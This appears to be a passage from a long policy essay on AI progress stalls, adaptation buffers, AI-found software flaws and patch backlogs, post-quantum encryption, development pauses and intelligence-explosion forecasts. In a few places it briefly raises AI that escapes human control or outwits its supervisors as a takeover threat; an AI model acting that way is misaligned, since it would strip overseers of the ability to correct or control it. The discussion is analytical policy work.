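Improvements in software work in the opposite direction. If training efficiency continued to double every 4.5 months, the rate Chan and colleagues give, it would rise about fortyfold in two years. Combined with 20 times more computing power, this would make the next run effectively 800 times larger. That is close to an upper limit, because a ban would restrict the experiments through which researchers find many of these improvements. However, a ban covering only the largest runs would leave much of this research untouched.

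### Widespread AI that never becomes good enough

Capabilities could also stall while investment continues. In *Slopworld 2035*, a story by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, people are harmed by relying on AI that is less capable than they are. Vernor Vinge's Age of Failed Dreams also begins with disappointing software, but its owners eventually abandon the failed projects, whereas the owners in titotal's story have invested too much to admit failure.

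A company called Vastum buys an architecture firm, dismisses 99% of its architects and offers customers a chatbot that designs buildings. The chatbot only fills in a form for a conventional program, and poorly paid workers in India secretly take over when a customer becomes frustrated. A property developer uses it to design a block of flats that has no boiler room, overheats in summer and suffers from black mould. The developer still makes a larger profit than he would have with real architects, because the design was cheap and the tenants pay for most of the defects.

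Other industries follow, and companies say the experts who object are protecting their own jobs. AI systems then get worse, because fewer skilled people remain to produce the work the systems learn from or to correct the systems' mistakes. Aircraft crash after airports replace 90% of their controllers, and blackouts become more frequent. Finally, an AI-based missile-warning system mistakes a group of balloons for an attack and starts a nuclear war.

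The AI safety movement achieves little in this story. Most of its members keep predicting an intelligence explosion, which helps Vastum attract investors. They blame every failure on AI having developed the wrong goals, though the cause is usually poor quality. After several of their predictions fail, the public stops listening to them, even though AI is by then doing enormous damage.

titotal thinks the story as a whole is very unlikely and offers it as an illustration of present dangers. Some of its details come from real cases. An American charity for people with eating disorders announced that it would replace its staff with a chatbot, which then advised people to lose weight. Amazon presented some of its shops as fully automated, but workers in India reviewed 70% of the transactions.

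Some of titotal's evidence about the limits of AI is out of date. The essay relies partly on language models' poor results on mathematical olympiad problems, but AI has since won an olympiad gold medal. If progress stalled now, the world would have much more capable systems than the ones in the story. Their bad output could be rarer but also harder to notice, since people check a system less carefully when it is usually right.

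The history of expert systems suggests that a stall is more likely to lead to Senator's "realism", rather than something like Slopworld, if the people who decide to use AI also pay for its mistakes. The companies that bought expert systems also paid to maintain them, so they soon noticed when the systems were not worth the cost. In titotal's story, the buyer profits while someone else suffers, and the government has abolished almost all liability for bad buildings. Governments could encourage realism by making companies as liable for the work of their AI systems as for the work of their employees.

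### What preparedness would lose and gain

Funding for preparedness would probably fall along with funding for AI. Safety teams at AI companies depend on the same investors as the rest of the company, and managers who need to cut costs may see little urgent need to study the dangers of models that nobody can build yet. Public funding might not make up the loss. Britain, for example, withdrew its support for AI research when researchers had no large private industry to turn to.

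Staff would be harder to replace than money. After 1987, established professors mostly kept their posts while students and young researchers lost opportunities. Safety research is a young field with few permanent jobs, so it might lose a larger share of its people. If they moved to other work, restoring the budget would not immediately replace their experience.

Attention to advanced AI might suffer most in a stall. The 33 years between the two surveys of AI timelines included most of both winters and the whole expert-systems boom. A government seeking expert advice then would have found few specialists who had thought about human-level AI at all. Officials could also assume that the danger had ended because models had stopped improving, even though existing models would keep spreading and getting cheaper to run.

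A stall would give institutions time to write laws and train inspectors, but time alone achieves little. More than two decades passed between the collapse of expert systems and the revival of neural networks, and there is little sign that governments used that time to prepare for advanced AI.

Researchers would also have a fixed system to study. If a thorough safety test takes six months and developers release a new model every three months, the results always describe an outdated model. In a stall, the results would stay relevant, and hospitals or courts could learn from years of experience with the same system. Researchers could also spend longer studying how a model works internally.

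How much of that knowledge stayed useful after the stall would depend on how progress resumed. If new money allowed developers to build larger versions of today's models, much of the knowledge would still apply. But progress might restart with a different method, as it did after the last winter. Engineers could read an expert system's rules one by one, whereas what a neural network has learned is spread across a huge number of parameters that people can hardly interpret. Someone who had spent the 1990s learning to check expert systems for errors would have had to start again to learn how to check neural networks.

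A government could reduce the risk of missing an important advance by giving a small group of researchers secure funding to track unfashionable methods as well as those in use. "Learning representations by back-propagating errors", by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, appeared in 1986, when attendance at AI conferences was at its peak. A government that watched only expert systems, the fashionable method at the time, would have missed it.

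## What a delay buys, seen in computer security

A stall gives societies unplanned time, and officials may not notice that they have it. Computer security defenders have twice had a clearer warning. In 2026 they knew for months that AI able to exploit software flaws would soon be widely available, and they have known for decades that a quantum computer could break common forms of encryption. How they used that time is some of the best evidence on whether delaying a dangerous capability makes people safer.

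### The adaptation buffer

The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls such a period an adaptation buffer. She notes that training the best model gets more expensive every year, while matching any fixed level of ability gets cheaper very quickly once somebody has reached it. A government can keep track of the few companies that train the best models, but it will find it harder each year to stop a particular ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, from spreading.

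Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Toner thinks trying to restrict an ability forever would be intrusive and ineffective. She compares it to controlling nuclear weapons if bomb-makers needed less uranium every year. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She wants defenders to use the buffer to make the ability less harmful.

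Developers can lengthen a buffer by holding a model back, which postpones when its abilities become widely available. Researchers can also lengthen it by forecasting an ability earlier, because Toner counts the buffer from when people can clearly see the ability coming, which may be before any model has it.

Toner acknowledges that this could fail if several threats arrive at once or if defences take longer to build than the buffer lasts. It could also fail if somebody discovers a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave hardly any buffer. She doesn't apply the argument to AI that escapes human control. People have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools, but they have never lived with machines more capable than themselves.

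### Avoiding, defending and remedying

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) covers what defenders should do with a buffer. It defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from an AI capability without changing the capability or who has it. The equivalent in climate policy is building sea walls rather than cutting emissions.

They trace harm through a chain of events. Someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use does some initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Adaptation can break any of the last three links. If terrorists wanted to use AI to attack a power grid, governments and companies could respond in these ways:

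| Type of measure | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Makes the attack harder or less attractive to attempt | International agreements to trace and prosecute attackers |
| Defence | Makes an attempted attack less likely to succeed | Finding and repairing flaws in the grid's software |
| Remedy | Limits the damage once an attack has succeeded | Backup power for hospitals, drills for restarting the grid |

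To choose among such measures, a society has to repeatedly identify and assess the risks, work out and compare possible responses, then carry out the best ones and measure whether they work. Bernardi and colleagues call a society resilient if it can do this well.

The third step often comes late even when experts agree about the first two. Governments took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. Bernardi and colleagues give three reasons: the people who need to act may not know what the experts know, institutions may lack money or staff, and some measures require countries to cooperate. AI makes shortages of money and staff worse, because new risks may appear faster than institutions can deal with the old ones.

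### How long a buffer might last

A simple calculation gives a first idea of the time available. Suppose a capability costs C when it first appears, and its price then falls k-fold a year. After t years it costs C/kᵗ, so someone with a budget of B can afford it after

t = ln(C/B) / ln(k)

Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a criminal group with $10,000 must wait ln(1,000)/ln(13), or about 2.7 years, to afford a capability that costs $10 million at first. Because the wait grows with the logarithm of the starting price, a capability that cost ten times as much would give defenders only eleven more months.

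The rate of decline matters more, and estimates vary widely. Epoch AI had earlier found declines of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance it tracked, and warned that the fastest declines might not last. Bernardi and colleagues give an older example of a much slower decline. Training GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later another company offered to match it for a tenth of the price.

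| Fall in price per year | Where the figure comes from | Wait for a group with $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2-fold | Training a model equal to GPT-3, 2020–2022 | 6.0 years |
| 9-fold | Slowest fall in Epoch AI's earlier estimate | 3.1 years |
| 13-fold | Epoch AI's estimate of September 2026 | 2.7 years |
| 40-fold | Matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions | 1.9 years |
| 900-fold | Fastest fall in Epoch AI's earlier estimate | 1.0 year |

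The calculation leaves out several things. Epoch AI's figures cover the price of running models, which may not fall at the same rate as the price of training them. A benchmark score is a poor guide to whether a criminal could carry out an attack, which takes skill and a vulnerable target as well as a model. A company that sells access to its model can also refuse dangerous requests, even when they are cheap to answer.

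The most serious omission is that criminals may not have to pay to develop a capability at all. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), anyone with suitable hardware can run the model. So can anyone who steals a copy of the weights. The buffer ends as soon as criminals get the capability by any route, so a calculation based on price can greatly overestimate how long it lasts.

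### Five months of warning about software flaws

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish without human help. The company did not release the model to the public but gave it, through Project Glasswing, to about 50 partners responsible for important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update published in May, explains that no company yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model.

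A comparable model, GLM-5.3, was available to everyone by early September. Its developer, the Chinese company Zhipu AI (known abroad as Z.ai), had initially held back the weights for safety reasons. According to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, thought this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay. Z.ai said it had added several layers of protection. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged these too weak to limit misuse, though they work for Anthropic, a competitor.

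So the buffer lasted about five months. In a broader comparison, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best models with private weights had six to seven months earlier. Both figures are far below 2.7 years because a second well-funded developer paid to develop the capability and then released the weights.

### Why repairs lagged behind discoveries

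Defenders used those months mainly to look for flaws. Glasswing's partners found more than ten thousand serious ones in their own software within about a month, but outsiders cannot see how many the partners repaired. Open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain, is easier to follow because Anthropic publishes a running count of the flaws its models find there. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to a security mailing list, recorded the May count, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November count.

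| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Of these, patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The backlog of reported but unpatched flaws roughly tripled. Over those 164 days Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day, and maintainers patched about three. At that rate they would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if no new reports arrived.

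An outside count by the security company VulnCheck looks worse. In Anthropic's public ledger of individual flaws, VulnCheck found 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that the ledger recorded only 15 new fixes between early September and early November.

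The number of repairs is almost certainly higher than 217. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that VulnCheck counted only flaws marked "fixed" in the ledger, whereas Anthropic's figure of 629 covers every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a repair. By Anthropic's measure, maintainers repaired 208 flaws between September and November, not 15. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells data on security flaws, and Anthropic has an obvious interest of its own. But even by Anthropic's figure, maintainers had patched only one reported flaw in eight.

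In May, Anthropic offered three explanations for the low number of repairs. Maintainers were still early in the 90 days they usually get before the details become public, some repairs had gone uncounted, and the people who do the work were overloaded. By November the first explanation was much weaker, because many of the reports were more than 90 days old.

Much of the overload came from checking whether the flaws were real. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws that Anthropic's models had found, and confirmed 6,009. Only 1,862 had reached maintainers by this route. Anthropic acknowledged in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that its human capacity for checking was the bottleneck. It had begun sending unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for them, which got the reports out faster but left volunteers to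 do the checking.

Those volunteers found many of the reports less useful than they looked. Of 34 reports about curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, its maintainers rejected 19, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had nine still to assess. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared severity ratings for the same flaws and found that Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. If nearly every flaw is marked urgent, the ratings don't help maintainers decide what to repair first.

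Organisations that employ their own engineers did much better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Companies using another Claude model to scan their own code patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Oracle moved from quarterly to monthly security updates, according to The Next Web. The same few months of warning therefore helped software companies far more than volunteers, some of whom asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design fixes.

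Companies also keep adding new software that needs repair. Researchers at the security firm Alt Security examined programs built on a standard that lets AI assistants operate other computer systems. They privately reported dozens of flaws, and many were still unrepaired in late November, according to *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026).

A patch protects users only after they install it, and neither count covers installation. Hospitals and power companies often have to test an update before installing it on equipment that must keep running.

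### Shorter deadlines and the flaws attackers use

Anthropic responded to the backlog by giving maintainers less time to fix flaws before it publishes them. From January 2027, it will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them instead of 90, and other flaws after 45 days. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that the old deadline relied on nobody else being likely to find the same flaw first. That is no longer a safe assumption now that several capable models are available.

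Suppose somebody else has a 5% chance each month of discovering a given flaw. The chance over three months is then 14%. If better models raise the monthly chance to 20%, the three-month chance rises to 49%, and a one-month deadline cuts it to 20%. But publishing an unrepaired flaw is certain to reveal it to attackers, so the shorter deadline makes people safer only if it gets repairs done sooner. Anthropic says it will supply a patch with its reports where it can and negotiate longer deadlines for systems that are hard to update, such as critical infrastructure.

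Attackers exploit only a small share of the security flaws that people find. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, an article on the French technology site Clubic, reported that researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 flaws by mid-November. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, but the share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. At that rate, attackers would have exploited about six of the 442 flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic, but they had exploited two.

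If the share of flaws that attackers exploit stays at 1.4%, twice as many flaws means twice as many exploited flaws. Defenders can't ignore the other 98.6%, since they don't know in advance which flaws attackers will choose. But because so few are exploited, maintainers who choose well which flaws to fix first can remove much of the danger without clearing the whole backlog, which is a good reason to improve the severity ratings.

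By 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, no serious attack had been publicly linked to the model. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert took this as evidence against banning open models. It is some evidence that a capability can spread without immediate disaster. But a month is a short time to plan an attack, and investigators often can't tell which model, if any, an attacker used.

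### Replacing the world's encryption

The second warning came much earlier, in 1994, when the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could solve the mathematical problems that protect most encrypted messages and digital signatures. No such machine existed then, but an attacker can record encrypted messages today and read them once one is built, so messages that must stay secret for a long time need protection well before that happens.

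The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed this as a rule. Some secrets will leak if x + y is greater than z, where x is how many years the data must stay secret, y is how many years it takes to replace the encryption, and z is how many years remain until a quantum computer can break it. A health service that wants to keep records private for 25 years and needs ten years to replace its encryption would have to start 35 years before such a computer exists.

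The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began searching for replacements in 2016, 22 years after Shor's result. Cryptographers around the world proposed methods and spent years trying to break one another's. NIST published the first three standards for this "post-quantum" cryptography in August 2024 and has proposed withdrawing the vulnerable methods by 2035.

The switch to post-quantum encryption went quickly where a few companies could make it for everyone. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, reported in October 2025 that more than half of the human traffic reaching its network used this encryption. Browser makers had included it in automatic updates, without most users knowing.

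Digital signatures, which prove that a website or a software update is genuine, were much further behind. This was partly a sensible choice, because nobody can forge a signature today with a machine that arrives in ten years. Signatures were also harder to replace, because one made under NIST's main new standard is about 2,400 bytes, compared with 64 for a common older kind, and every organisation that issues or checks signatures has to support the new format. Bank cards, cars and industrial controllers may need new hardware.

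Old methods can stay in use long after the official date for abandoning them. NIST stopped approving 1024-bit RSA, an early form of encryption with short keys, for new signatures at the end of 2013. Some older systems still relied on it in November 2026. That month, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in it within weeks.

On 30 November, Anthropic published more surprising results. An internal Claude model had found a faster quantum method for solving certain problems related to lattices, the mathematical structures on which two of NIST's three new standards depend. Three other papers from the same project supported the security of some lattice systems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of outside cryptographers, found that the method does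 not break NIST's standards. The panel expects the method to improve and advised organisations to continue the move. NIST said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards.

In the same week, US officials urged organisations to switch faster, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". They were responding to a separate, unpublished set of discoveries about the encryption now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Anthropic's *Security* page lists a joint statement on the transition, dated 2 December.

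The advice therefore changed the schedule more than the goal. In Mosca's rule, z had become smaller or at least less certain, so an organisation that had planned to finish in 2035 had reason to start on its most sensitive systems immediately. It could do so within months if it had already listed where it used encryption. Otherwise, it would have to make that list first.

The results also showed the value of NIST's decision not to rely on lattices alone. One of its first three standards uses a different kind of mathematics, and in 2025 it chose another non-lattice method as a backup for encrypting messages. When AI raised a doubt about lattices, organisations with systems designed to make methods replaceable had an alternative, even though nobody had predicted this surprise in detail.

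Planning is easier in computer security than in most fields, because the threat from quantum computers was precise and one trusted institution could choose the replacement algorithms. Even so, the work was unfinished 32 years after the warning. Repairing software flaws had no such coordinator and depended on hundreds of separate projects with very different resources.

### Choosing to delay

Anthropic and Z.ai delayed releasing models they had already built, but the main proposals of 2026 would slow the development of new ones. These proposals include Amodei's call for the whole industry to move more slowly, Christiano's pause in algorithmic progress and Ord's monthly limits on capability growth.

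There is less agreement on who should enforce such a delay. A statement organised by the Center for AI Safety in November criticised Anthropic for dropping its unilateral commitments to pause, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). Anthropic had been circulating a draft law in Congress that would let the government block a model only if it convinced a court that a catastrophe was imminent. A court would probably be easier to convince after a model had been tested than before it was built.

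How defenders can use an adaptation buffer depends on whether a company delays a model's release or its development. If the company builds the model and holds it back, defenders can study the danger and use the model itself to prepare, as Mozilla did. Until someone builds the model, defenders have to prepare from forecasts.

Suppose, in the earlier example, that leading developers pause for a year just before they would have built the $10 million capability, while prices elsewhere continue to fall 13-fold a year. When the capability finally appears, it costs about $770,000. The criminal group with $10,000 can still afford it 2.7 years after the pause began, so defenders have only 1.7 years to prepare once it appears. If the pause also stopped the research that makes AI cheaper, the group would have to wait another year, and defenders would have the full 2.7 years. A pause aimed at misuse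 therefore needs to cover more than the largest training runs.

Critics of delay for its own sake can point to the backlog of flaws. If GLM-5.3 had been released five months later, maintainers working at the rate they kept between May and November would have produced about 490 more patches, and thousands of reports would still have been open. Doubling the rate of repair between May and November would have produced slightly more patches than that, and the benefit would have continued afterwards. Funding maintainers and the checking of reports might improve safety more than a longer delay, and it would not require rival companies or countries to agree. Toner supports short delays for the same reason, provided that defenders work urgently during them.

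Supporters of a pause can reply that people usually work out how to use extra time only once they have it. Glasswing's organisers did not know that checking reports would be the main bottleneck until they had thousands of reports to check. A delay also reduces the chance of several threats arriving together, which is the case Toner fears most. Toner's objection does not apply to the strongest argument for a pause, which concerns AI that could escape human control. If the first sufficiently capable system is itself the danger, a buffer that begins when somebody builds it is no use, so researchers need the time beforehand.

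A company acting alone can gain only as much time as its lead over its rivals. For hacking ability in 2026, that lead was about five months. A longer delay would need Chinese developers to take part, and Z.ai's decision to hold back its weights suggests they may accept some restraint, if only for a few weeks. It would also need a way to handle the computing power that can build up during a halt and speed up progress once the halt ends.

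A delay could end on a fixed date or when developers and defenders have met a stated condition. A fixed date is easier to agree on, but it arrives whether or not anyone has prepared. Christiano's pause would instead last until companies could protect their models from theft. Governments could set similar conditions for releasing a model that is good at hacking, such as repairs to a named set of critical programs and working backup plans at hospitals. An independent judge would need to decide whether the conditions had been met, because a developer losing money would want to say they had, while a competitor or a committed opponent of AI might never agree.

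## How expecting an explosion changes judgments of risk

Patches, backup generators and pauses all take money or time, and how much people will give up depends on what they expect AI to do soon. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion within two years will rank problems differently from someone who expects steady progress, and may decide that some aren't worth working on. Warnings of an explosion also reach the public, who may demand protection, ignore them, or stop listening if the predicted year passes without an explosion.

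### Leaving everything else to superintelligence

Some of the sharpest criticism of that ranking comes from people who expect an explosion themselves. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher Will MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse reject an "all or nothing" view that they consider common among people who expect superintelligence. On that view, humanity permanently loses power unless developers align superintelligent AI. Once it is aligned, people can use it to solve all their other problems, so work on anything except alignment can wait.

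MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. They estimate that human research effort grows by about 4% a year, while AI research effort could grow at least 25-fold a year once it matches the human total. To show the effect on decisions, they imagine the events of the past century compressed into a decade. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within twenty-four hours would probably have been far riskier.

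They accept that some work can wait. If AI will soon find new drugs far faster than people can, a chemist who searches by hand today mainly helps patients in the years before that AI arrives. But they think waiting is a mistake when a problem will arrive before the AI that could help with it. For example, a politician or the head of an AI company might use AI of intermediate ability to seize power, and would then control any superintelligence that came later. Having "aligned" AI would help little, because it would do what its owner wanted.

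Waiting is also a mistake when the chance to act will disappear. Treaties take years to negotiate, and the people in charge during an explosion will mostly be those in office when it starts. Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win, because the winner would have no reason to sign. For example, the United States and China could promise that whichever builds superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's later resources to a 20% chance of all of them. If, for illustration, the value of resources rose with their square root, the guaranteed share would be worth 45% of the maximum and the gamble only 20%.

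Finally, work done now can affect who gets AI's help and when. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in March 2025, civil servants in sensitive posts in Britain and the United States could not easily use the best public models. Unless governments change the rules restricting access before an explosion, officials could spend its most important months without the AI advice everyone else was getting.

This test assumes that superintelligence is coming and asks what to do before it arrives. It offers less protection if superintelligence comes late or not at all. If governments stopped funding ordinary drug research in 2027 and the AI meant to replace it arrived in 2057, patients would have lost thirty years of new medicines.

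### Which challenges need an explosion

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a long list of "grand challenges", developments whose handling could greatly affect how the future goes, and they say that societies would face many such challenges without an explosion. Their descriptions allow a rough sorting:

| Challenge | If progress is gradual | What an explosion would change |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered diseases | The danger grows as making DNA gets cheaper and takes less skill | Less time to stockpile protective equipment |
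| Tiny armed drones | Engineers can already build flying drones the size of a bumblebee | Factories might quickly build one for every person on Earth |
| Persuasion by AI | Advertisers and propagandists already have the money and the motive | People would have to judge conflicting advice while events moved faster |
| Seizure of power | Possible once AI can replace soldiers and officials who might disobey | One group could gain a decisive lead before others responded |
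| AI systems that may be conscious | Lawmakers would face the question as AI became more humanlike | Companies might create vast numbers before any law existed |
| AI takeover | Possible if AI becomes able to outwit its supervisors | Fewer generations of weaker AI to learn from |
| Building objects atom by atom | Perhaps a distant prospect | Could arrive within years |
| A rush for resources in space | Likely to develop slowly as launch costs fall | The first country or company to arrive could come to dominate the rest |
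| Far larger nuclear arsenals | Unlikely without an enormous growth in industry | Self-expanding industry could make them affordable |

Only the last few depend heavily on an explosion, and even those would come mainly from what MacAskill and Moorhouse call an industrial explosion, in which robots and factories build more robots and factories. For the others, an explosion would mostly leave less time to prepare and make several problems arrive together. If a government bought protective suits because it expected an explosion in 2027, and no explosion came, it would still have the suits.

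Some of their advice does depend on the forecast. They suggest that developers could make an explosion less abrupt by starting it sooner. Faster progress in algorithms now would leave fewer improvements for AI to find later, so the peak rate of change would be lower. This might give people more time when they most need it. But if progress would otherwise have stayed gradual, speeding up AI research now would leave people fewer years to prepare.

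### A bet on one path

Later in 2025, Forethought criticised a related habit of concentrating on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match or surpass people across a wide range of intellectual tasks, and treating AI's earlier effects as a distraction. Many people who think about AI risk do this, and they are implicitly betting on something close to the silent intelligence explosion, in which superintelligence arrives in a world much like today's.

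The world could look very different by the time any explosion begins. In what Forethought calls a "turbocharged economy", AI that still needs human partners speeds up business and research for years beforehand. Many people lose their jobs, others become enormously rich, and different groups may hold political power when AGI arrives. On another path, "epistemics first", AI changes how people find information and make decisions before it can do much on its own. Governments might then understand their situation much better than they do now, or AI assistants might mislead them and their voters.

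Each path calls for different preparation. Before a silent explosion, it makes sense to work on automating safety research and planning a coordinated slowdown, and to leave the rest until later. In a turbocharged economy, people would need laws for AI agents and ways to stop power from concentrating. If AI changed information first, they would need to measure which AI tools they could trust. An adviser who spent five years persuading today's officials to accept a detailed slowdown plan might find that they had all left office.

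The best case for the bet depends on two beliefs. The first is that AI will advance too quickly for weaker systems to spread and change much. The second is that safety researchers could do more good in a silent explosion, because few other people would be paying attention. Forethought doubts that these researchers would be well placed to help in such a world. It also points out that only people today can influence the early changes, while people in the future can work on later ones. By the autumn of 2026, AI safety was no longer an obscure subject, which made the second belief harder to hold.

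Forethought suspects that the silent explosion gets too much attention partly because it is easier to picture than a world that AI has already changed several times. An expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) similarly said that the "wonderful stories" in popular books on AGI make AGI easy to discuss but don't show that it is the greatest risk. These are opinions, and neither source measured how a vivid scenario affects a researcher's priorities.

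### Beliefs about history and the future

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticised research on existential risk more broadly. They argued that the field's most influential framework, which they called the "techno-utopian approach", ties the study of human extinction to a moral vision of a vast and technologically advanced future. Most people do not share this vision, and Cremer and Kemp feared that it could be used to justify dangerous measures. They wanted researchers to study the causes of catastrophe separately from the ethics of the far future, and to give the public more say over policy recommendations.

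Their criticism helps explain why the all-or-nothing view can be tempting. Unemployment or a lost election can seem minor if a good outcome means trillions of happy lives spread across the galaxy. But people can fear extinction without that vision, because even someone who cares only about people alive today has a strong reason to avoid a catastrophe that would kill them all.

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) trace expectations of AI to beliefs about history. They divide the debate between "transformationalists", who expect AGI to change society profoundly, and "sceptics", who don't. In their view, the two camps disagree less about the technology than about three questions that science cannot settle: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can usefully predict, and whether new ideas will keep overcoming the obstacles to progress.

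Expecting an intelligence explosion can influence a forecast that looks neutral. In his book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom set aside the singularity arguments of Vernor Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil and relied on surveys of experts. But about 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had run, and the response rate in one survey was 31%. People who already took AGI seriously were more likely to attend and to answer. Politicians can then mistake one camp's opinion for a consensus. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, treated a statement on AI extinction risk as a warning from "scientists and experts", although experts were deeply divided.

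Fisher and Severini also think belief in AGI can be self-fulfilling, because companies and governments that consider it inevitable will race to build it first and so bring it closer. But expecting an explosion has led others, such as Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, to want developers to slow down. Whether the belief leads people to race or slow down depends on whether they think their rivals would slow down too.

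The paper appeared in January 2025, and researchers have since found ways to measure part of what it treats as philosophy. Its third question is roughly whether r, the returns to research effort, is above or below 1. Evidence on r and METR's data from Anthropic now bear on the answer, but the published ranges for r are so wide that people's answers can still depend heavily on temperament.

### Whether the dispute is worth having

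The economics writer Noah Smith says that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco is about whether recursive self-improvement is near and whether developers should slow down to prevent an intelligence explosion. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026), he writes that he is increasingly sceptical that this is the right discussion. He still takes the danger seriously. Two months earlier, in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026), he had argued that both sceptics and China needed to be "properly scared".

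The debate he summarises may stay unresolved for some time. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress had accelerated, but that each further step required more research spending. Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics, because a computer can check many of the results. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and by the autumn of 2026 one had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Both arguments could be right for a while, since developers can progress faster while spending more on each step, as long as investors supply the money.

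Williams distinguishes between AI's direction and its speed, which helps separate what governments need to know now from what they can leave open. A health ministry can accept that AI will eventually help people design viruses, and prepare for it, without deciding whether that will happen in two years or ten.

The probability of an explosion matters more when a measure is expensive. Suppose a measure costs C, prevents a loss of L if an explosion happens, and is useless otherwise. It is worth taking if the probability of an explosion is greater than C/L. Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an explosion before 2029, and Daniel Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. By either estimate, a measure that costs 1% of the loss it would prevent is worth taking. One that costs 30% is worth taking by Kokotajlo's estimate but not by Erdil's. Their disagreement therefore hardly affects the case for screening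 DNA orders, but it could decide whether a country accepts years without new AI models.

The fastest path to advanced AI leaves the least time to prepare, so people who plan for an explosion argue that it should set the deadline. This is a strong reply to the charge that they are betting on one path. A government that prepares for 2027 but turns out to have until 2040 has spent some money early, while one that prepares for 2040 may have nothing ready in 2027. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that AI may not be able to speed up some of the slowest work, such as negotiating treaties or training officials.

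This reply works well for measures that help on every path, but less well if preparing for a fast path uses up what a slow one would require. A country that assigns all its AI specialists to an emergency plan for next year will have none left to train inspectors for the next decade. Vinge noted that a singularity would make long-term planning impractical, and people who firmly expect one may neglect such planning even if it never comes. A sensible plan could set an early deadline for urgent work while protecting a separate budget for projects that take fifteen years.

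### Nearer dates and support for policy

Experts who warn that AI is coming soon often hope the public will demand action. In March 2024, Anil Menon of the University of California, Merced, and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University tested the effect of such warnings on 2,440 American adults, whom they randomly assigned to four groups. Three groups read about experts who expected AI to threaten jobs by 2026, 2030 or 2060, while a control group received no timeline. The texts mentioned workers ranging from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses.

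The nearer dates did not generally make people more worried about losing jobs. They also did not increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining, according to UC Merced's abstract for *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that read a forecast, those participants were somewhat more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but their views on policy were no different.

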